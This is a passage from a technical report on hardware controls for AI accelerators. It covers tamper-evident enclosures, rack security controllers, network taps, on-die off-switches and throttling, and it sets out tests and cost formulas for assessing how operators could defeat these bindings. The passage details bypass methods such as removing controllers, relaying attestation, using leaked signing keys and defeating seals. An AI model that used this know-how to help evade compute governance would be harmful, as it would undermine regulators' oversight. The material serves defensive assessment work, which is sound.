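A larger enclosure can contain the cooler, but the heat still has to get out. Air cooling needs openings, which an attacker could use. Petrie and Aarne suggest filling these openings with metal-coated foam that blocks any straight path inside, and using radio signals to detect changes in the foam's shape. With liquid cooling, the pipes could pass through the wall, or a closed loop inside could transfer its heat to a second loop at the boundary.

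Larger enclosures are probably quicker to design, because they can follow standard tray and rack dimensions instead of fitting one accelerator closely, but they are harder to keep shut. Petrie and Aarne would prefer never to reopen an enclosure, and suggest including enough spare accelerators to tolerate failures. At the failure rate in the table, about 26 of the 72 GPUs in a sealed rack would fail within four years. Even at a third of that rate, which is consistent with Meta's newer data, about ten would fail. Spares on this scale would cost far more than Petrie and Aarne guess developers would tolerate, which is 1–2% in typical cases and 5% to satisfy regulations.

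A rack would therefore need an authorised way to be opened. An inspector could watch the repair and reseal the enclosure, or a signed permit could disable the sensors during the work. The key that signs such permits would then need the same protection as the keys for licences and pairing.

### How well the best enclosures resist attack

Designers can learn from cryptographic coprocessors, small computers that protect valuable keys such as those of banks. FIPS 140, a US government standard, rates their physical defences. In April 2025 Petrie and Aarne found four devices with its highest rating, level 4, sold by IBM and a company called Private Machines. Nobody had publicly broken any of them, although an attack had defeated an older IBM model. The makers publish little about their defences, so this record is hard to interpret. The devices also have less heat to dissipate than an AI accelerator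 does.

Petrie and Aarne conclude from public literature that the best enclosures are very difficult to defeat, but that states can probably do it. They could not estimate how much effort each additional break would take. This matters because an attack that takes a laboratory a month per device might yield a few secrets but would be too slow to free 8,000 GPUs.

Recent evidence on enclosures for AI hardware is thin. Petrie and Aarne cite a prototype that detects intrusion by radio, but its detection had been tested only with metal probes. They also mention a flexHEG prototype, but it measures power and so does not test an enclosure. Cankaya's 2026 paper, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, still lists tamper-evident enclosures that factories could quickly mass-produce and retrofit as an open research problem. He considers shielded rooms built to government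 secrecy standards unsuitable for mass deployment. He also warns that published work in this field is probably a small part of what exists, so others may have run tests without publishing them.

### A container around accelerators that cannot protect themselves

Cloud customers have a related problem when they want to run confidential work on older accelerators in a data centre whose owner they do not trust. *Confidential Computing with Heterogeneous Devices at Cloud-Scale* (Dhar, Sridhara and colleagues, 2024) proposes a "security controller" for each rack. The controller shares a container with "nodes", the accelerators and other devices that lack their own protection. It encrypts data that leaves the container, blocks transfers between nodes working for different customers, and resets each node before a new customer uses it.

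Dhar and colleagues warn that someone with physical access could connect the nodes directly to each other and bypass the controller. Their design therefore routes all of the nodes' traffic through the controller and encloses the nodes and controller in a container. A microcontroller monitors pressure and vibration sensors for signs of a break-in. If it detects one, the system resets and erases the customer's data. The attestation report includes proof that the microcontroller is monitoring the container, so a customer can refuse to send data if that proof is missing.

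This answer assumes that commercial sensors can detect every practical way into the container. Dhar and colleagues cite an earlier system that relied on similar sensors, but their evaluation measures performance rather than resistance to a break-in. A data centre is also full of fans, pumps and technicians, so sensors sensitive enough to detect careful drilling might often give false alarms.

The reset is the more serious problem for enforcement. It suits a customer, because it erases their secrets before an attacker can read them, but it leaves an owner who opens the container with accelerators that still work. To bind the accelerators to the controller, a designer would have to replace the reset with permanent disablement or add a gate that stops each accelerator from working without the controller.

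Performance would be less of an obstacle. In tests and simulations with AI, database and storage workloads, the controller added 1.5–5% overhead on average. Each of its chips can handle 12.96 gigabytes a second and occupies 0.46 square millimetres. Dhar and colleagues calculate that one could serve 2,236 AI accelerators running an image-recognition model that needs only 5.4 megabytes a second per accelerator. Eight GPUs sending 50 gigabytes a second each would need 31 chips, with a total area of about 14 square millimetres.

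### Network taps and guards instead of trusted chips

Rival states might not trust any security chip, even inside a perfect enclosure. Cankaya, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, points out that researchers have hidden malicious changes in a chip by altering only the chemical treatment of its transistors, which is nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. His working draft proposes taps on the network cables of AI servers, with physical monitoring and repeated computation in place of a chip that both sides trust:

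1. A tap copies the traffic on a cable and computes hashes of groups of packets.
2. The hashes leave the data centre over an optical fibre that a passive glass splitter divides, so both sides receive identical copies. The operator keeps the original data and recomputes the hashes to confirm that the tap has sent nothing else.
3. Later, the verifier selects some hashes at random, and the operator supplies the matching data to isolated computers in the data centre.
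4. Separate computers, trusted respectively by the operator, the verifier and a third party, repeat the declared work and check it against the agreed rules.
5. If their results match, the system releases a short verdict to both sides.

The operator cannot change a record after the tap has hashed it, and does not know which records the verifier will choose. If a fraction p of the records are false and the verifier checks n of them, the chance of finding at least one false record is

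1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Checking 3,000 records gives a 95% chance of catching an operator who falsifies one in 1,000, however many records there are. Repeating an AI computation exactly is difficult because rounding depends on the hardware, the software and the number of requests processed together. The operator would have to record those details.

Cryptographic proofs might eventually replace the isolated computers. Cankaya cites a system that took 803 seconds on one A100 to prove a single pass of 2,048 tokens, or fragments of text, through a model with 13 billion parameters. At that speed, 3,000 such proofs would take one A100 about 28 days, a small amount of computing for a large cluster. But such proof systems calculate with integers and do not yet reproduce how AI hardware rounds numbers.

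The taps are useful only if all the traffic passes through them. Guards, cameras and inspections therefore have to prevent anyone from running a cable around them, and sensors have to detect suspicious radio or sound signals. Cankaya regards seals and PUFs as useful extra layers but would not rely on them alone, so the binding depends mostly on the security of the building. Training is harder to monitor than ordinary use of a model, because the perimeter might have to include the entire training cluster or the taps might have to handle its much faster internal links.

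Some hidden communication would remain, and Cankaya considers reducing it below kilobits per second more realistic than eliminating it. At one kilobit per second, copying a 140-gigabyte model out of the building would take about 35 years. But the same channel could carry nearly 11 megabytes of text a day, enough to send out the answers from a great deal of forbidden use. Cankaya leaves open how much covert work such a channel would permit.

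The proposal is designed for covert adversaries. If an operator cuts a tap's cable, the verifier notices the missing hashes, but the GPUs keep computing. The taps could give a regulator evidence for refusing to renew a licence, but only a check in the accelerator could enforce that refusal by stopping the GPUs. Cankaya requires a system that can be deployed in weeks or months, but his draft lists installing and powering the taps securely among its unsolved problems.

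### Thousands of off-switches on the die

Putting enforcement on the die leaves no separate controller for an operator to unplug. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes building thousands of small "security blocks" into each accelerator. Each block controls a simple but essential operation, such as some of the chip's additions or the routing of data within it. The block generates its own random number and needs a licence for that number from an authoriser, such as a regulator, much as a whole GPU would under the direct licensing described earlier. The licence grants an allowance measured in operations instead of hours, which returns to zero whenever the chip restarts.

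In this design, an attacker has to disable most of the blocks, rather than a single licence check, without damaging the circuits beside them. If the attacker edited a chip with a focused ion beam and each edit succeeded 99.9% of the time, only about one chip in 22,000 would survive 10,000 edits. Petrie also expects the features of advanced chips to be too small for most common editing tools.

Each block of circuitry needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would need 400 million, or 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion. Each block also needs its own licence, which makes renewals larger than with an ordinary licence. At 64 bytes per signature, each renewal would take 640 kilobytes per chip, or about 5 gigabytes for 8,000 GPUs. A technician could still carry that much data into an isolated data centre, but the authoriser would have to produce 80 million signatures.

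Repeating the same block does not protect against a design flaw or a stolen licensing key. Petrie therefore recommends several kinds of block, including some that use different cryptography or none. He would build the authoriser's public keys into the circuits so that nobody could change them, but a stolen licensing key would then stay valid for the life of the chip. Requiring several parties to sign, and using different keys for different batches, would limit the damage.

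The main threat in his analysis is a secret project, with a budget of around $1 billion, to unlock more than 10,000 chips. Resisting a state is more ambitious, because a state might infiltrate the chip's design or manufacture. For off-chip enforcement, the authoriser could also be an attested controller. The blocks would then act as a gate with thousands of separate checks.

### Slowing the chip instead of stopping it

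An off-switch stops permitted work as well as forbidden work. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma and Forzani, 2026) proposes four adjustable limits on a GPU's memory system, intended mainly to slow a dangerous AI model while leaving other programs usable. Three affect the L2 cache, a fast memory that the whole chip shares. The fourth restricts access to the smaller shared memory inside each processor core.

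Ma and Forzani simulated an A100 running prefill, in which a language model processes the user's prompt, and decode, in which it generates the answer. The table shows the slowdown at the strictest setting.

| Limit | Prefill | Decode |
|---|---|---|
| L2 capacity cut to an eighth | 80% | 3% |
| L2 response rate cut to an eighth | 66% | 19% |
| Shared-memory access cut to an eighth | 63% | 17% |
| L2 delay increased eightfold | 3% | 80% |

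No single limit is enough, because an evader could choose work that the limit barely affects. A regulator would therefore want to restrict both L2 capacity and L2 delay. But the results cover running models, not training them.

The limits require little new hardware. Each adds at most about 10,700 flip-flops (circuits that store one bit) and reuses methods already common in processors. Most of the six other programs tested, including graphics and scientific computing programs, slowed much less than the language models. Limiting L2 capacity took the longest to have its full effect, about 80,000 clock cycles. The paper gives this as 50 milliseconds, but at the A100's clock speed of 1,410 megahertz it is about 57 microseconds.

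Ma and Forzani assume that nobody can alter the chip's circuits, and they leave others to decide when to apply the limits and how to secure the command. For binding, the limits should fail closed, so that the chip stays slow until a current licence or an attested controller lifts them. Throttling would also be a gentler response to a suspected break-in than destroying the chip, since an inspector could restore full speed after a false alarm.

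### How long on-die enforcement would take

Petrie and Aarne estimate that accelerators with integrated hardware would replace older ones 3.7 to 7.9 years after the manufacturer starts work. They allow one to four years to add the hardware to all leading accelerator designs, which they call a rough guess because NVIDIA does not publish its design schedules. They then add 2.7 to 3.9 years for the new accelerators to displace the old ones, based on data from the research institute Epoch AI. If work started at the end of 2026, this would happen between autumn 2030 and late 2034, well after the 2027 deployment that Petrie and Aarne wanted.

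Simple circuits could shorten the design work. Petrie's blocks use standard components, and Ma and Forzani deliberately chose mechanisms that chip designers already understand. But even if the design took no time, the old accelerators would remain useful for frontier development for about three or four years. Epoch's figures assume that the world's stock of AI computing power keeps growing at its recent pace, and slower growth would keep older chips important for longer.

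Displaced accelerators would no longer be useful for developing the most advanced models, but they could still run existing models or train smaller ones. A country that cannot buy the newest chips might depend on them for longer than estimated. Enclosures, guarded buildings and other retrofits would remain the main options for these older accelerators.

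## Testing a proposed binding and pricing its defeat

When a vendor claims that a gate, network card or enclosure binds an accelerator, a regulator needs an assessor to attack the binding on real hardware and record what the accelerator can still do. Assessors have little earlier work to draw on. Ma and Forzani note that enforcement mechanisms are still largely policy proposals rather than buildable designs, and Ansari finds that the mechanisms treaty verification needs most are also the least mature.

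### Fixing the claim and the adversary

The assessor first asks the vendor for a claim that a test could disprove, such as "No GPU in this server works for more than ten minutes without its controller's approval." This claim is testable because it specifies what the GPU may do, under what condition and for how long, whereas "The controller prevents misuse" is too vague to test.

The assessor should also write down which adversary the claim assumes, including whether it wants to avoid detection, how many accelerators it has, and how much money and time it can spend. An adversary that owns the server may also have accelerators that never had a controller. Petrie and Aarne warn that someone could divert components before a guarantee processor is installed, which is harder when the processor is on the accelerator's own die.

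### Eight tests and three verdicts

Five of the tests come from the five questions for judging a binding. The others cover relays, false repair claims and leaked keys.

| Test | What the assessor does |
|---|---|
| Remove | Takes the controller out before start-up and again during a job, and tries an accelerator that never had one |
| Rewrite | Offers the controller altered firmware and an old signed release, and looks for flaws in its checks |
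| Silence | Cuts the controller's connections to the accelerator and to the regulator, one at a time |
| Deceive | Supplies false, repeated and missing readings, and sends work by routes the controller cannot observe |
| Replace | Fits an ordinary part, then a genuine controller from another server |
| Relay | Runs the genuine controller elsewhere and forwards its messages |
| False repair | Requests a new pairing while the old part still works |
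| Key leak | Uses a test version of each signing key as a thief would, then times the recovery |

An error message is poor evidence that a GPU has stopped, so the assessor should run real jobs and measure their speed before the test, during it and after a restart. Suitable jobs are a model answering questions on one GPU, a training run inside one server and a training run across several servers. A single job could mislead because a limit that slows one kind of work may barely affect another, as in Ma and Forzani's simulations. Each test must also last longer than every grace period in the design. If the controller allows 72 hours without contact, a one-day test cannot show whether the GPUs ever stop.

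Each test ends in one of three verdicts:

- **Pass:** the accelerator stops, or slows to the level the claim permits, within the permitted time.
- **Detect-only:** the accelerator keeps working, but the regulator gets evidence that the operator cannot suppress, soon enough to act on it.
- **Fail:** the accelerator keeps working and the regulator gets no such evidence.

Against an overt adversary, detect-only counts as a fail. If the assessor could not run a test, the record should say "untested".

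Repeating a test shows how reliable the mechanism is. If the assessor removes the controllers from 30 servers and all 30 stop, up to about 10% of servers could still have a faulty check, at 95% confidence. With 300 servers, the figure falls to 1%. But repetition finds only faulty units, and a cleverer attack might defeat every unit. The assessor should also run the system for several weeks without attacking it and count the false stops. Petrie acknowledges that flaws in his on-die security blocks could prevent legitimate use, and a faulty gate could do the same.

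OpenPRoT's *Threat Model*, part of an open specification for a platform's root of trust, provides a format for the record. It requires companies to list each threat with an identifier, a description, the assets at risk and the countermeasures. For a binding, the assessor should also record what the accelerator still did and how they know.

Such evidence varies greatly in strength, as *New Research on Tamper-Indicating Seals* (Johnston, 2006) shows. Johnston's team at Los Alamos National Laboratory developed 393 attacks on 244 kinds of seal. It proved only 7% of the attacks in rigorous blind or double-blind tests with the seals' users or inspectors, and another 7% in informal tests. For 52%, a demonstration or briefing convinced the users, and for the remaining 34% the team relied on its own judgement. Johnston counted a seal as defeated only if the attack fooled the inspection procedure.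 A detect-only verdict needs the same kind of test, with inspectors who do not know which servers the assessor has opened.

### What a FIPS 140-3 certificate covers

Vendors may offer a certificate in place of some of these tests. FIPS 140-3, the current US standard for cryptographic modules, has four levels, which NIST describes as qualitative. The table draws on summaries from the security-testing company atsec (2019) and AMD's *Physical Security*.

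| Level | Physical protection | Firmware check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Production-grade components | An approved integrity check |
| 2 | Tamper evidence and an opaque covering | A digital signature or a code made with a secret key |
| 3 | A strong enclosure that detects and responds to tampering at covers and doors | A digital signature |
| 4 | Detection and response around the entire module, and protection against induced faults | A digital signature |

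A level 4 certificate would be good evidence that an operator could not easily steal a controller's keys, but not that the accelerator stops without them. According to AMD, a module should respond to tampering by immediately erasing its unprotected secrets. A GPU with no gate doesn't need those secrets, so erasing them would not stop it.

A certificate for a small module also does not extend to a server that contains one. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) called it an outstanding challenge to make tamper protection work with an accelerator's cooling and fast connections. Petrie and Aarne suggest creating a similar certification process for the guarantee processor. Until one exists, FIPS can help with only part of the assessment. The assessor should also check which version a certificate refers to, because validations under the previous version move to a historical list on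 21 September 2026, according to Entrust's *What Is FIPS 140-3?*.

### Scoring the discovery and the repetition of an attack

Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating security products, gives a better idea of an attacker's effort. *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, divides an attack into two phases. "Identification" is devising the attack and demonstrating it once. "Exploitation" is repeating it on another device, and ENISA assumes that a different attacker does this by following written instructions.

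Evaluators give each phase points for time, expertise, inside knowledge, equipment and the number of samples. They may also add points to identification if the attack needed specially prepared samples. The sum determines the rating, and a product whose easiest practical attack scores 31 or more has "High" resistance. These rules come from a February 2025 draft. ENISA's download page for *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards* (2024) lists a final version dated 16 December 2025, which evaluators should now use.

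Adding the phases together can hide what matters most to a regulator. In the invented comparison below, the first attack extracts a key that every controller shares. It requires over a month, several kinds of expert, closely guarded design information and several types of rare equipment. The second requires one expert with specialised equipment, who takes between a week and a month to find the attack and another week to a month to repeat it on each further chip.

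| Factor | Shared key: find | Shared key: repeat | Chip by chip: find | Chip by chip: repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 5 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Expertise | 7 | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| Inside knowledge | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Samples | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Equipment | 7 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Total | 25 | 0 | 11 | 14 |

Both attacks score 25, which ENISA rates "Moderate". The first gets no points for repetition because the instructions can include the stolen key. For an operator with 10,000 chips, the second attack would take one expert more than 190 years, while the first would need no further research. An assessor should therefore ask for the two subtotals.

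ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025) is a closer match for an enclosed controller. It uses the same two phases but adds as many as nine points if the attacker needs a week or more of access and might be noticed. An owner working in its own building may not face that risk of being noticed. A box that scores 35, the minimum for "High", could therefore score only 26, which is "Moderate", when the attacker is its owner.

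The smartcard method makes a similar assumption about samples. It treats an attack as impractical, and the product as highly resistant, if repeating the attack takes 500 samples, or in some cases fewer. A thief might struggle to obtain 500 smartcards, but an operator with 1,000 servers already has more controllers than that.

In the method for security boxes, an attack is complete only when the attacker reaches an "asset". If the vendor lists only secret keys as assets, an operator who destroys the controller and keeps the GPU running has not completed an attack. The assessor should insist that the list include control over the accelerator's work.

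Certification also involves only a limited amount of testing. ENISA expects testing a new smartcard chip from scratch to take about three person-months, and a state could spend far longer. PSA Certified (2024) runs a fixed-time laboratory evaluation of roots of trust in connected devices, aimed at "scalable software attacks". Such an evaluation would be a sensible early check on a controller, but it would not show whether the accelerator depends on that controller.

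### Fixed cost and cost per chip

The same two phases give a formula for the price of defeating a binding:

total cost = F + mN

If finding a method that defeats the binding costs F and applying it costs m per chip, then defeating the binding on N chips costs F/N + m per chip.

Suppose that finding a firmware flaw costs $5 million and using it on each further chip costs nothing. Developing a way to alter the circuit board costs $1 million, and making the alteration then costs $2,000 per chip. These figures are invented.

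| Chips | Firmware flaw: total | Firmware flaw: per chip | Board work: total | Board work: per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $5 million | $50,000 | $1.2 million | $12,000 |
| 2,000 | $5 million | $2,500 | $5 million | $2,500 |
| 10,000 | $5 million | $500 | $21 million | $2,100 |
| 100,000 | $5 million | $50 | $201 million | $2,010 |

The methods cost the same at 2,000 chips, where the board work costs as much as the extra $4 million for the firmware flaw. Board work is cheaper below that number, and the firmware flaw is increasingly cheaper above it. Making the flaw twice as expensive to find would add only $50 per chip for an operator with 100,000 chips.

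Software attacks are also faster. If the $2,000 pays for 20 hours of a technician's time, altering 10,000 boards would take 100 people a year, and a project that large is hard to hide. An operator could instead install altered firmware on the same number of chips over a network. Another operator could then use the same flaw without paying to find it again, although ENISA notes that rival criminal groups might not share their methods, and rival states might not either.

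Petrie and Aarne similarly aim for complete security against non-invasive attacks, which can scale, but only resistance to invasive ones. However, a manufacturer can fix a firmware flaw, while a modification to the board may keep working for the life of the hardware. The fix helps only if the accelerator will not run without it.

An assessor also has to define m carefully. If one controller governs eight GPUs and bypassing it costs $2,000, the cost is only $250 per GPU. Board work on 10,000 GPUs would then cost $3.5 million, less than the firmware flaw, and the two methods would cost the same at 16,000 GPUs. Failed attempts also add to m. If a GPU is worth $30,000, also an invented figure, an attack that ruins one in 20 adds $1,500 for each GPU attempted. The original board work, at $2,100 per GPU, costs only 7% as much as the GPU itself.

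Johnston's seal data provide real figures for both parts of the formula. For the fastest attack on each seal, the fixed cost averaged $78 for tools and supplies, and devising the attack took an average of 2.3 hours. Defeating each further seal of the same design cost an average of 62 cents and took an average of 1.4 minutes. At those averages, defeating one seal on each of 12,500 servers, enough for 100,000 GPUs, would cost about $7,800 in materials and take 292 hours, or about seven weeks for one practised person.

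These were seals from 2006 or earlier, and the estimate ignores cameras and guards. Still, it casts doubt on Petrie and Aarne's expectation that it would be difficult to open a large share of a data centre's enclosures undetected, at least where ordinary seals are the main defence. Expensive seals were barely better, with each extra dollar adding an average of 0.3 seconds to the attack. Johnston found simple, inexpensive countermeasures to 60% of the attacks. These more often changed how people installed and inspected the seals than the seals themselves.

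### Four designs compared

The comparison assumes an adversary who owns the servers. The first design is a program in the BMC that meters a licence by power draw and cuts the GPUs' power limit when the licence expires. The other three use a checking NIC to prevent groups of more than 64 GPUs from exchanging data at high speed. The GPU in the second design accepts any NIC, while the GPU in the third works only with its paired, attested NIC and repeats the attestation check every ten minutes. The fourth puts the whole server in an enclosure, with a checking NIC on every data connection that leaves it, and opening the enclosure destroys the NICs' signing keys.

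"E" marks a verdict supported by a published test or a deployment of comparable hardware, and "I" marks one inferred from how the parts work.

| Test | BMC program alone | Checking NIC | GPU that demands an attested NIC | The same GPU and NIC, enclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove | Detect-only (I) | Detect-only (I) | Pass (I) | Pass (I) |
| Rewrite | Fail (E) | Detect-only (I) | Pass (I) | Pass (I) |
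| Silence | Detect-only (I) | Pass (I) | Pass (I) | Pass (I) |
| Deceive | Fail (E) | Fail (I) | Fail (I) | Pass (I) |
| Replace | Detect-only (I) | Detect-only (E) | Pass (I) | Pass (I) |
| Relay | Fail (I) | Fail (I) | Fail (I) | Pass (I) |
| False repair | No pairing | No pairing | Pass if permits expire (I) | Pass if an inspector attends (I) |
| Key leak | Fail (I) | Fail (I) | Fail (I) | Fail (I) |

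Only three of the 30 verdicts rest on evidence. Ivanov put altered firmware on Supermicro BMCs, whose flaws now have fixes; Kimpson and colleagues hid computing work from a power meter; and Amazon uses its own NICs in NVIDIA's racks. Every verdict on the last two designs is an inference, because nobody has published a test of a GPU that refuses to compute without an attested controller.

The detect-only verdicts for the first two designs assume that the regulator expects regular reports and investigates when they stop. A relay avoids triggering an investigation by keeping the reports coming. The checking NIC passes the silence test because it forwards nothing without a current approval, but traffic can bypass it through the server's other network connection. That route stays open even if the GPU requires the NIC. Enclosing the server closes it, provided that the operator cannot open the enclosure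 unnoticed or add another connection.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes an enclosure much like the one in the fourth design, but makes permanent disablement of the AI chip optional. Without that option, the paper's design would pass only if the chip could not work without the secrets that the enclosure erases.

No design passes the key-leak test, because the assessor has to assume that the most damaging key has leaked. For the last two designs, that is the key that signs the GPU's firmware. An enclosure doesn't help, because an operator with that key can load firmware that lacks the gate without opening the enclosure. A firmware flaw that let an operator switch off the gate would have the same effect, and the passes in the table assume that the assessor has found no such flaw.

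Suppose an enclosure makes the board work ten times as expensive, at $20,000 per chip. By the cost formula, bypassing the binding on 10,000 chips through board work would then cost $201 million, but an operator who could find the firmware flaw would still pay $5 million. The designer should therefore spend any additional money on securing the GPU's firmware and the keys used to sign it.
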